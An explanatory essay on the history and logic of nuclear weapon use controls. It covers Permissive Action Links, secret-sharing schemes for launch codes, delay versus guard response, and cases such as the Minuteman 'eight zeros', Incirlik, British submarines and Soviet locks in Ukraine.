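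The card identifies the President to the command centre. The sealed authenticator lets a crew check a message from the command centre. The crew is often hours' travel away and has no chance to speak to the President. Neither the card nor the authenticator unlocks a weapon. Bellovin noted that even the "football", the briefcase that an aide carries near the President, contains authorization codes, not PAL codes.

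Presidents have been careless or unlucky with the card. Jimmy Carter's codes reportedly went to the dry cleaner's with his clothes. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the FBI accidentally took Reagan's codes. A book published in 2010 claimed that Bill Clinton lost his while in office. These mishaps were probably more likely to stop a President from ordering a launch than to let someone else order one. Someone who found the card would still have had to reach the command centre and pass as the President, while the President might have been unable to prove his identity in an emergency.

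### Splitting a code between people

The simplest form of split knowledge is to give two people half of the code each, but with a four-digit code, each person then has only 100 possibilities left to try.

Addition can split a code between two people so that neither learns anything about it. Suppose the code is 4821. One person gets a random number, say 7350, and the other gets 7471. The numbers add up to 14,821, and dropping the first digit gives 4821. Either number alone is consistent with all 10,000 possible codes. Anderson wrote that banks manage the keys for cash machines this way. But the code can't be recovered from the remaining number if either person dies or loses theirs.

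Threshold secret sharing lets a group open a lock even if some members lose their keys. *How to Share a Secret*, by the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no fewer. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method needs only one number per person.

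In the two-person version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the line. Two points determine a line, so the two people can find the secret together, but neither can do so alone because many lines pass through a single point. The scheme does all its arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime, so that one point gives no clues about the secret.

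Take the secret 7, the prime 11 and the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The three shares are:

- *f*(1) = 10
- *f*(2) = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2
- *f*(3) = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5

Any two people can now recover the secret:

| Shares combined | Slope of the line (modulo 11) | Secret, *f*(0) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Second and third | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 6 = −4, or 7 |
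| First and third | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The first person knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and since the slope was chosen at random, all 11 secrets remain equally likely. For a four-digit code, the prime has to be larger than 9,999. With a prime of 10,007, one share leaves all 10,000 codes possible. To require three people instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

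Sharing a code this way helps with both sides of the custody problem. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed and a 1 percent chance of leaking what it holds, and that the sites fail independently:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the code | Chance of a thief getting the code |
|---|---|---|
| One copy at one site | 10% | 1% |
| Full copies at three sites | 0.1% | 3% |
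| Two sites, both needed | 19% | 0.01% |
| Three sites, any two needed | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Five sites, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Extra copies make the code safer from loss but easier to steal, and requiring shares from both of two sites has the opposite effect. The threshold schemes protect against both loss and theft better than a single copy does. The improvement would be smaller if one attack could hit several sites or one spy had access to more than one. Shamir also noted that the organizer can issue new shares without changing the secret. Shares from different sets cannot be combined, so a spy who steals one this year and another from a new set next year learns nothing.

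No public source shows that any nuclear weapon uses this scheme. Anderson wrote that fear of a decapitation attack helped inspire secret sharing and that military users typically require two people out of a larger group, but he did not name a weapon that works this way. Shamir's examples were safe combinations and company cheques. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, cited a *Time* magazine report on the control of Russia's nuclear weapons as an example of a rule requiring two people out of three. Even if the report was right, ordinary keys and switches can enforce such a rule without Shamir's mathematics.

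### Gustavus Simmons and the cut-off missile battery

Gustavus Simmons worked on both PALs and the mathematics of sharing control. He led the Sandia group that developed the first PAL in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024). He described its purpose as "separating the possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it".

Simmons later argued that real organizations need more than a simple threshold. If any two colonels or any three majors can release a missile, then one colonel and two majors should also be able to, but separate schemes for colonels and majors would not allow this. A treaty might require two Russians and two Americans to agree, and extra Americans should not be able to replace the Russians. Simmons also thought that most people could not remember a random string of 12 letters and digits. Anderson reported a similar finding from the weapons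 laboratories, that codes of more than 12 digits were unusable in battlefield conditions, which may help explain why the longest known PAL codes have 12 digits.

Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, applied these ideas to a missile battery with a dozen officers. In peacetime, only their superior commander should have the power to enable a launch. But if an enemy destroyed the commander's headquarters, the officers could not launch. The commander could enable the missiles early in a crisis, but that is when a mistaken launch is most likely. Sending each officer a share of the code at that point would be slow and error-prone, because communications might already be failing.

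His solution was to hand out the shares in peacetime but make them useless until the commander sent one more number. Before it arrived, even all 12 officers together would know no more about the code than an outsider, but afterwards any two of them could launch.

Simmons built his scheme from geometry, but the example above shows the principle. Suppose any two officers can recover 7, and the missile's code is 4. The commander sends 8, because 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Until the 8 arrives, the code could be any of the 11 values. A second missile with the code 9 needs a different message, 2, so the commander can release one missile and not the other without issuing new shares. The flaw in this toy version is that once two officers have worked out the 7, either could use the commander's next message alone.

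The commander must also be able to take the authority back. Simmons saw that this would require changing both the missile's code and the number that activates the shares, or the officers could reuse the old ones. The missile's code could change automatically, perhaps every day, or a recall message could move the missile to the next code in a stored list. If a recall message were used, the equipment would also produce a number that the battery could send back to prove it had carried out the recall. Simmons presented the battery as a plausible example and did not say that any real unit worked this way.

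After Sandia made him its first Senior Fellow in 1986, he studied recall, or how a President could relock unused weapons once a nuclear war had begun. He made some progress on codes for releasing only selected weapons, but told Sandia Lab News that he had found no effective way to regain control of weapons that crews had already unlocked. The technology he needed did not exist during his career.

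Simmons also developed ways to authenticate data for arms-control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat. Anderson described a danger in one Carter-era proposal, under which the United States would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos and Soviet sensors would have reported only whether each silo was full. A digital signature would have shown that each report was genuine. But some signature methods use a random number, and whoever builds the sensor can choose that number to hide a message in the signature. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, so the Soviet Union could have learned which silos to target.

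### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

Public-key cryptography would remove the weakness that Simmons saw in shared keys. Every crew could have a public key to check the digital signature on an order, but only someone with the matching private key could sign one. Capturing a crew or stealing a codebook would not help anyone forge an order. This makes it plausible that Kennedy's 1962 order on locks led the NSA to the idea of public-key cryptography, as Jim Frazer, the agency's former chief cryptographer, said at Simmons's retirement colloquium in 1993.

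Frazer's statement is the best evidence for the claim because he had held a senior post at the agency. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also said the agency had the technique a decade before academics published it. However, CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a University of Illinois report on a lecture by Bellovin, noted that Inman offered no proof.

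Simmons's agreement with Frazer is weaker evidence, because minutes earlier Simmons had told the same audience that he learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. He said he had immediately seen what it could do for nuclear command and had rewritten a talk on the plane to Australia. Soon after the colloquium, Bellovin (1993) asked why Simmons had not known about the technique if the NSA had developed it for his own field. The agency may have kept the technique secret from Sandia, or Simmons may not have been free to say what he knew.

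Bellovin guessed that the NSA invented digital signatures to prove who had sent an arming code. He based this on one sentence between two censored passages of Wiesner's memo, where Wiesner wrote that the locks would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by troops. But the locks could do that without signatures, because any lock that takes hours to get past is a deterrent. Bellovin also suggested that the NSA, which avoids sending keys unencrypted, may have needed a safe way to get new codes into a PAL. Public-key methods can provide one.

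Signing launch orders would also be impractical over the radio system that reaches deeply submerged submarines. It carries about one bit a minute, so a 320-bit signature would take more than five hours to send. Signatures could still have been used on faster links. Anderson went further than Bellovin, stating that US systems now use public-key cryptography to keep technicians from learning the master code. He cited no document for this, and his account of the history is not always reliable. He described Kennedy's order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the order came four months before the crisis.

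Britain's claim to have invented public-key encryption is much better documented. James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea in 1970, and his colleagues found practical methods over the next few years. They called it "non-secret encryption", according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Bellovin pointed out that the British did not invent digital signatures, so the NSA could have invented those first.

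## How long can a lock hold against someone who has the weapon?

Published estimates range from a few hours to forever. In 1962, General Taylor estimated that the combination lock on the Jupiter missiles would hold for two to four hours. In 1987, two scholars wrote that the newest locks would stop even an attacker with the skills of a weapons laboratory. Nobody outside the classified programme can check either estimate. A few hours of delay are also useful only if someone arrives in time to take the weapon back.

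### Why designers count hours

A locked weapon has to contain nearly everything it needs to explode, because its crew must be able to use it soon after the code arrives. Someone who steals it has all those parts and can work on them in private. With unlimited time, skill and equipment, they could in principle take the weapon apart and use its nuclear material to build another. No lock can rule that out, so a designer can only increase the time, skill and equipment an attacker needs.

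Official definitions accept that a lock may only delay unauthorized use. The Department of Defense wrote in its 1996 manual that PALs "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" from achieving a nuclear detonation. The Department of Energy's current order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), defines use control as "precluding or delaying" such a detonation. It also counts the theft of a nuclear explosive as unauthorized use in itself, so a lock that holds after a theft is only a partial success.

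A figure for delay means little without a description of the attacker. The same lock might hold off an untrained soldier for days and a team of specialists for an hour. Stevens recalled that Sandia's engineers had no performance specification to design against in the early 1960s, because nobody had defined the threats or how a weapon should respond to them. Some designers resorted to comparisons, and one, quoted by Dan Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman in 1989, likened bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

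The delay a lock provides can also shrink over time as tools improve and secrets leak, so the Department of Energy requires periodic reviews of its controls against new threats and technology. It also requires protection against parts secretly altered during manufacture to override the controls. If such a part got into a weapon, the lock might add little or no delay, because the attacker would have done much of the work before the theft.

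### From buried locks to weapons that disable themselves

Caldwell, a political scientist, wrote in 1987 that the first PALs were simply attached to the weapon's circuits, where an intruder could bypass them fairly easily. Designers then buried the lock deep inside the weapon and disguised its appearance and markings to make its purpose unclear to anyone without the manual. These stages overlapped, since Agnew's 1961 prototype already had a buried decoder and many weapons in Europe still had combination locks two decades later.

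Burying a lock makes each attempt slower, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure ruined the weapon, the chance would stay at 10 percent however much time the attacker had.

This is the reasoning behind disablement. Engineers at Livermore began work in 1961 on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. Later designs put a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon. Piercing the skin automatically causes damage that the attacker cannot repair.

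The better technology took longer to reach the weapons. According to Stevens, Sandia took over the work in 1963, finished its development projects by about 1965, and then shelved the technology until a customer appeared. The design eventually went into weapons with Category D and F locks.

A weapon that has disabled itself must go back to the weapons plant for reassembly, so an attacker who wants to use it has to do the plant's work. This stops a group of thieves but may only delay a country with its own nuclear weapons industry. Sandia's terminology allowed for this, since Stevens defined command disablement as making parts of a weapon inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat".

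The Department of Defense describes two kinds of disablement:

- **Command disablement.** A person starts the process, which disables essential parts without an explosion.
- **Active protection.** The weapon senses an attempt to reach its critical parts and damages or destroys them automatically.

Command disablement is useless if the guards are dead, absent or unwilling to act. Active protection does not depend on them, but it may respond to a technician's mistake as well as to a thief. Neither is installed on every US weapon.

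Before either system existed, troops in Europe had a cruder method, described in a 1961 manual, which was to blow up their weapons just before an enemy overran the site. On a tour of European bases, Stevens watched troops rehearse this and was impressed by their efficiency. On reflection, he was troubled by the damage from destroying a whole site's weapons, and he knew little at the time about how such explosions spread plutonium. Disabling weapons without an explosion avoids most of that damage, so a commander has less reason to hesitate.

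Disablement creates another always/never dilemma. If one weapon in 1,000 accidentally disabled itself each year and nobody noticed, about 2 percent of the weapons would be useless after 20 years. That is twice the rate of duds that planners had accepted in the early 1950s. An enemy agent who had no hope of firing a weapon could also disarm it by deliberately triggering the protection. The Department of Energy calls this "denial of authorized use" and requires protection against it as well as against unauthorized detonation.

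### Could a weapons laboratory get past a modern lock?

The strongest public claim for the later locks comes from Stein and Feaver's 1987 study, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*. They wrote that an attacker who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory "would be unable to successfully cause a detonation without knowing the code".

Admiral Gerald Miller had been more cautious eleven years earlier, in hearings published as *First use of nuclear weapons* (House Committee on International Relations, 1976). He said the military had developed PALs "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". When members of Congress asked for details, he repeatedly declined to give them because the subject was highly classified.

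The two statements can both be true. Miller was describing the purpose of the whole PAL programme, which still included simple combination locks. Stein and Feaver were describing only Category D and Category F, the two most advanced types. They also introduced their claim as something "currently believed", so it reports expert opinion in 1987, not a test result. An outsider cannot tell whether the experts had watched a skilled team fail or had only reasoned that one would.

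Three decades later, one of the two scholars still described the locks in similar terms, telling the Senate that PALs made a weapon inert, so that anyone who stole it "would be stymied" (Feaver, 2017). He was referring to weapons deployed in the later Cold War in remote places near possible battlefields. His description is a reasonable summary of what the locks were for, but it is too strong for the old combination locks.

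### When is a delay long enough?

Guards and locks work together. The Department of Defense describes an adversary's path to a nuclear weapon as a function of time, and wants physical barriers to slow the adversary so that security forces have longer to respond. For a lock on a weapon that someone has already seized, the rule is:

delay > detection time + response time

The delay, detection time and response time are all measured in hours. The delay and detection time both start when the attacker begins work on the lock. The response time starts when someone raises the alarm and ends when troops regain control of the weapon. The lock has worked if they regain control before the attacker defeats it.

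Suppose a lock holds for six hours, the guards notice the theft after half an hour, and troops then need four hours to retake the weapon. The troops recover it four and a half hours after the theft, an hour and a half before the lock fails. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time. All the figures are illustrative except the 36 hours it took to notice the missing warheads at Minot.

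| Situation | Delay | Detection | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 hours | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | Troops arrive 1.5 hours early |
| More skilled attacker | 3 hours | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | Troops arrive 1.5 hours late |
| Thieves move the weapon and troops must find it | 6 hours | 0.5 hours | 48 hours | Troops arrive 42.5 hours late |
| Detection as slow as at Minot | 6 hours | 36 hours | 4 hours | Troops arrive 34 hours late |
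| Nobody notices the theft | 6 hours | Never | None | The lock eventually fails |
| No force able to respond | 6 hours | 0.5 hours | Never | The lock eventually fails |

Any time the lock holds before the alarm is raised is wasted. In the Minot row, the lock's six hours run out 30 hours before anyone starts looking. Doubling the lock's strength would not help, because the lock would have to hold for more than 40 hours. A cheap seal or a more frequent count of the weapons might do more good than a much better lock. This is one reason the Department of Defense wants guards to detect intruders as far from the weapon as possible. If they raise the alarm before anyone reaches the weapon, the whole delay is available for the response.

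Moving the weapon makes the response much harder. The Department of Energy calls regaining a weapon "recapture" if it is still within one of the department's sites and "recovery" if it has left. A recovery force has to find the weapon first, and the search may take longer than the journey to reach it. The department funds research into technology that would help with both recapture and recovery.

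An average delay can also be misleading. Suppose a lock is equally likely to hold for any time between three and nine hours, depending on the attacker's skill and luck. The average is six hours, which seems to leave a comfortable margin for troops who regain the weapon after four and a half hours, but they would be too late a quarter of the time. A planner should use the shortest time in which a credible attacker might defeat the lock.

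The rule is much easier to satisfy if the weapon disables itself before the attacker gets past the lock. The relevant delay is then the time needed to rebuild the weapon, so even a slow search has a good chance of success.

### The bombs at Incirlik

The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 showed how much depends on the response. The United States kept roughly 50 B61 bombs in underground vaults at Turkey's Incirlik air base. According to Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes*, mutinous troops used a tanker aircraft from the base to refuel fighters threatening Ankara and Istanbul, and the base then lost electricity. Some of the NATO forces whose loyalty the bombs' security relied on had joined the coup.

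Two informed outsiders gave estimates of how long it would have taken to defeat the bombs' protections. The estimates differ roughly a hundredfold, and no public test can settle which is closer. Cheryl Rofer, who had worked at Los Alamos, thought that someone might defeat a PAL "within weeks or months". Consortium News quoted Eric Schlosser, who had written a book about nuclear accidents, as saying that "a few hours and the right tools and training" would be enough to open a vault, remove a weapon and bypass its protective switches.

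Rofer concluded that the danger was small even if the lock could be beaten. She expected determined and well-equipped people to be pursuing the thieves the whole time, so the thieves could not work long or carefully enough to bypass the lock. If the lock would hold for two weeks, the pursuers would have almost that long to find the bomb, but on Schlosser's estimate they would have to retake it the same day.

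A lock also does nothing against an attacker who does not want a nuclear explosion. Schlosser pointed out that someone could destroy a bomb in its vault and release a radioactive cloud.

Rofer's reasoning applies to thieves but not to a hostile government. If Turkey's leaders turned against the United States, the guards would be little more than "a speed-bump for Turkey's armed forces", according to The War Zone's *U.S. Reviewing Options for Pulling Nuclear Bombs Out of Turkey*. An American force sent to recover the bombs would have to fight a NATO ally's army inside Turkey. If Washington decided against that, Turkey would have unlimited time to defeat the locks, and even one that held for months would eventually fail.

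This worry returned in 2019, after Turkey invaded northern Syria. An American official told The New York Times that the bombs were "essentially Erdogan's hostages". *Urgent*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, repeated the remark and discussed withdrawing the bombs, which would remove the problem without relying on any lock.

Two features would still help if no rescue came. The War Zone reported that handlers can disable a B61 fairly quickly by entering the right code, but they would have to do so before losing control of the vaults and accept that they might be ruining American weapons over a false alarm. The bombs also need continuous maintenance, so a captor who took long enough to defeat the lock might end up with a weapon that no longer worked properly, unless the captor could maintain it.

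### What does the clean record prove?

There is no public account of anyone defeating a modern PAL, or of anyone stealing an American nuclear weapon and trying to unlock it. The best-documented attempts to defeat a lock were tests that Sandia's own side arranged on a prototype of the first electromechanical one.

According to Stevens, Sandia sent the prototype lock to a National Security Agency facility in Washington, where specialists spent about two weeks trying to discover its code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied, so he kept experimenting and found a way to get the code. Anyone relying on the agency's test alone would have overestimated the lock's strength.

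Kane's success tells us little about later locks, which use different technology. It does show why a few failed attempts are weak evidence, and statistics can show how weak. Let *p* be the chance that a serious attempt defeats the lock. If *n* attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that all of them fail is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this probability equal to 5 percent gives a cautious upper limit for *p*, because any larger *p* would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is approximately 3/*n*. The table gives the exact values because the approximation is poor for very few attempts.

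| Serious attempts, all failed | Highest success rate consistent with the record (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

It would take about three million failed attempts to show in this way that an attacker has less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody will run that many, which is another reason use control has no counterpart to the safety standard for accidents.

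The number of serious attempts by real adversaries to defeat modern PALs is unknown and may be zero. Thousands of locked weapons have spent decades in storage, but that time doesn't test a lock unless someone attacks it. If nobody has, a weak lock would have the same record as a strong one.

Even a real attempt that failed would be only weak evidence that a lock is strong. Suppose attacks fail 99 percent of the time against a strong lock and 50 percent of the time against a weak one. A single failed attack would then only about double the odds that the lock is strong.

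To be good evidence that a lock is strong, failed attempts to defeat it also have to be relevant and independent. A hundred failures by amateurs would be almost no evidence that a national laboratory would fail, and repeating one method many times would be closer to a single attempt. Successes are not independent either, because an attacker who finds a method can reuse it on every weapon with the same flaw.

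If a thief had bypassed a lock and set off a weapon, everyone would know. No such explosion has occurred, which is good evidence that guards, locks, alliances and the fear of retaliation have worked in combination so far. It does not show how much the locks contributed.

A defeat in a laboratory would be much easier to hide. The Department of Energy (2010) strictly limits access to information that would significantly help an adversary detonate a weapon without authority, and this would include details of a successful bypass. The laboratories test their locks against skilled teams in classified work, so most serious attempts on modern PALs have probably taken place where the public would not hear about a success.

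## Which forces went without locks or left them open?

Several nuclear forces had no coded locks, and one had locks that every crew could open. Until 1977, American crews could unlock their Minuteman missiles without a code from outside the launch centre. American missile submarines had no coded control until the mid-1990s, and British ones still have none. Locks on these weapons would have restrained a country's own forces, and the people in charge usually worried more that a lock would block a valid order than that a crew would fire without one.

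### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later studied nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he recalled a conversation with Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that Minuteman missiles had locks. Blair told him that the locks had been installed but everyone knew the combination. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set it to eight zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialled in. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

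Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons for NATO, not Minuteman, though popular accounts often say SAC was evading it. According to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting for a feasibility report that August before deciding whether to put locks on the missile. SAC may have undermined a later instruction from McNamara, but these documents don't show it disobeying Kennedy.

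Blair's story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile unlocks it so it will accept a launch command. Blair (2015) quoted the same sentence as reading "enable or launch" and published a rebuttal based on Air Force documents.

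| Question | Blair's answer | The Air Force's answer to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| How did crews set the panel before 1977? | To eight zeros | It showed only the newer panel, according to Blair |
| Did eight zeros unlock the missiles? | Yes | No |
| Did crews need a code from outside? | Only from 1977 | Yes, in the 1970s and later, according to Blair |

Blair's documents are most convincing on the last question. A 1973 technical manual describes a panel with eight numbered wheels, which "under normal conditions" stood at 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on this panel, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. By March 1978, the checklist included entering an unlock code before turning the switch. SAC's official history for 1977 explains that the command wanted to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code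 from the centre. The code would instead arrive with the launch order.

The two sides directly contradict each other only on whether the missiles checked for eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, the panel passed on a "secure code" for the unlocking command when a crew member turned the switch. If the equipment already held that code and the zeros were only the wheels' resting position, the Air Force's denial could be literally true. It would also be true, though uninformative, if the Air Force meant that no crew had ever unlocked a Minuteman for a real attack. Whichever explanation is right, crews before 1977 had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The Air Force's account of an outside code doesn't fit the years Blair was describing, though it does fit the last years of the 1970s.

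Setting the panel to zeros would not have launched a missile by itself. Crews also had to open safes, verify launch codes and turn keys simultaneously, according to HuffPost, which cited the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. These launch codes were for authorization, so they would keep an honest crew from obeying a forged order but would not stop two officers who had decided to launch without an order. Only other crews could stop them, by refusing to add their vote or by cancelling the launch.

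SAC made the decision, and the lock would have restrained SAC's own crews. Blair thought SAC worried far less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a wartime order. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), agreed that the Air Force had generally resisted technical safeguards for this reason.

Blair had urged the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks, arguing that terrorists might seize a launch centre. The locks came into use in 1977, but according to SAC's history, the reason was to save on crews. SAC wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed equipment that would stop the other from launching alone. Like the services in Europe, SAC accepted an effective lock when the lock made something else easier.

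### American missile submarines

Published histories give three reasons why the US Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles: an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine at sea, no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and communications with submarines were difficult. Kennedy's 1962 PAL plan had included American carrier aircraft in European waters, but later accounts describe the Navy's weapons as unlocked at sea. Some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs that the Navy activated only when it brought the weapons ashore, so the locks protected against theft but not against misuse by the Navy's own crews at sea.

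The Navy relied on the crew instead of a lock. According to an officer writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, two junior officers decode an order when it arrives, and the executive officer and the captain must agree with them that it is authentic. The captain then authorizes the launch, and the weapons officer pulls the trigger.

John Weinstein, who worked on nuclear weapons policy for the Navy, described further safeguards in an article for the Naval Submarine League around 1988. Different people controlled the keys to different parts of the firing system, so the captain could not launch alone. The captain and the executive officer each had to give a separate authorization in a set format, and the captain could stop the launch at any point. Weinstein also quoted a 1984 memo from the head of the Navy, which stated that no submarine commander was "empowered" to fire nuclear weapons without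 authorization from the President or a successor. That describes a commander's legal authority, not what a crew could physically do.

An unauthorised launch would take more conspirators on a submarine than in a Minuteman launch centre. But a submarine crew lives together for weeks under one captain, so its members do not judge independently. If the captain convinced them that a false order was genuine, no other crew could cancel the launch.

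Poor communications were a weaker reason to leave submarines without locks than they seem. A U.S. Naval Institute article (January 1988) argued that submarines would probably fail in their wartime role because of deficient communications. Weinstein disagreed, writing that contact with submarines on alert had been virtually unbroken for two decades and that orders could reach them over many channels. If he was right, poor communications gave little reason to do without a lock. Even if the article was right, a lock would have added little to the problem, because a crew that received no order was not allowed to fire anyway. The lock would have made a difference mainly if the order got through but the unlock code did not. Wiesner had made a similar point in 1962 about the weapons in Europe. The record Weinstein cited was from peacetime, though, and nobody knows how many of the channels would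 have survived a nuclear attack.

The Navy's exemption ended after the Cold War, following a civilian review. In 1992 a committee chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, studied whether coded controls on weapons at sea were desirable and feasible. Most of its findings are still classified, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) found compelling evidence that the Pentagon had carried out the committee's recommendations on coded controls for missile submarines. Official documents from 1994 and 1995 mention plans to install the devices, and according to later accounts the installation was finished in 1996 or 1997.

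The new system requires a message from outside the submarine before the crew can use its missiles. According to published descriptions, the crew keeps some of the launch keys in safes that nobody on board can open, and the launch order includes the combination. SAC had made much the same change to Minuteman 20 years earlier. The submarine change also came when "always" had become less demanding, because the committee thought, as NTI noted, that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared. The committee also considered devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles after launch, but little is public about what it recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

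### Britain's submarines

British submarines carry the same American-built missile, the Trident D5, but have no PALs, "either physical or electronic". Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, attributed this to Britain's policy of "last resort". Gower had commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence.

Only the Prime Minister, or a deputy nominated in a crisis, may order a launch. Each new Prime Minister also writes a letter to the captain of every missile submarine, with instructions in case an attack destroys both the government and its ability to send orders. A captain who suspects such an attack must complete a long series of checks before opening the letter. If the letter orders retaliation, the captain must be able to launch without further contact with anyone. Gower therefore inferred that each submarine carries all the information needed to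 launch.

A coded lock would conflict with this policy if only London had the code, because an enemy could then disable the missiles by destroying London. A code kept on the submarine would survive, but unless several people each held part of it, it would restrain the crew little more than the zeros restrained Minuteman crews. Britain therefore has a stronger reason than the US Navy had to leave out a lock, because its crews might have to fire without receiving a message.

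The policy is also meant to deter attack. Since only the Prime Minister knows what the letters say, an enemy cannot assume that destroying the government would prevent retaliation. But Britain has to trust its submarine crews completely. Instead of a lock, it relies on checks before the letter is opened and a rule that two authenticated people handle a launch message at every stage. In normal times the missiles also have no targets set and are at several days' notice to fire, which makes a hasty launch less likely but does not block one the way a code unknown to everyone on board would.

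### A key for British bombs, a code for American ones

The WE.177, a bomb the Royal Air Force and the Royal Navy used from 1966 to 1998, had no coded lock. A crew member enabled it with a simple key, while comparable American bombs had PALs. Walker (2019), in *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*, put the stockpile at 270 by 1977, though other published estimates range from about 200 to more than 300.

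Access rules provided most of the protection that a lock would have given the WE.177. Nobody was allowed to be alone near a bomb, and storage staff formally handed each one to the officer in charge of loading, who then handed it to the aircrew. Defenders say the WE.177 did not need two keys because it was entirely British. That addresses the concern about allies that led the United States to put locks on its weapons in Europe, but not the risk that a British crew might use a bomb without orders.

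Published histories don't make clear why Britain chose a simple key, and the choice may never have been deliberate. Walker quoted Vic Macklen, a defence official, as saying in 1977 that Britain had never had any positive government policy on these shorter-range weapons, only what officials could get ministers to approve case by case. Money was also tight throughout the 1960s. Communications may have mattered too. Cheng wrote in *Britain's Nuclear Command, Control and Operations* that planners expected British bombers to lose contact with headquarters on their missions. That expectation is a good argument against a lock that needs a code in flight, but not against one that the crew opens before take-off.

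British troops who used American weapons did face coded locks. The British army in Germany had only American warheads, which the United States kept in its custody and fitted with PALs. A British soldier therefore needed an American code to fire one, while a British airman could enable a British bomb with a key. The locks differed because of who owned the weapons, since nothing suggests that the soldier was less reliable.

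The Thor missile, of which Britain hosted 60 from 1958 to 1963, was an exception. British crews manned the missiles, American officers controlled the warheads, and a launch needed a key from each side. The United States never put PALs on the Thors, perhaps because they left service just as the first PALs were arriving.

From 1958 the United States supplied bombs without locks for British aircraft, but its custody rules also made it harder for the Royal Air Force to spread those aircraft over many bases. Cheng reported a disagreement over who would have controlled the British army's warheads in a war. Some observers thought the Americans would have kept a veto, while others argued that the American guards would have left once the warheads were on their missiles, giving the British full control. Under either arrangement, a PAL could preserve the American veto only until the Americans released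 the code.

### The Soviet Union and the weapons left in Ukraine

Sources disagree on how firmly the Soviet Union locked its weapons. According to published accounts, the United States offered it PAL technology in 1971, and the Soviet Union later developed a similar system. But Reason's *Defense*, an article from around 1994, argued that nobody could verify Russia's longstanding claim that its firing procedures were just like American ones, and accused Russia of being evasive about its safeguards.

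Both accounts may be partly right, since the Soviet Union may have locked some weapons and not others, as the United States did for decades. Firing procedures are also separate from locks, so a rule like the two-out-of-three rule reported for Russia's weapons could exist with or without a coded lock on the warhead.

The best evidence that the Soviet locks existed comes from Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with physical possession of the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It could not readily use the weapons because Moscow controlled both the codes for their electronic locks and the system for sending launch orders. The locks, which could also have restrained Soviet officers, were now restraining the government of a new country. American officials had worried about a similar danger with their own weapons in Europe.

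Ukraine was also in a much better position than a thief to defeat the locks. It had a large missile industry and years to work on the weapons, and Russia could not have recovered them by force without risking a war. By the reasoning in the previous section, Ukraine would eventually have defeated the locks if it had tried hard enough. In 1994, however, it agreed to give up the weapons and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the locks had to last only until the negotiations succeeded. There is no public record of a serious attempt to get past them, so the episode provides little evidence about how strong they were.

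### Should a country share its locks?

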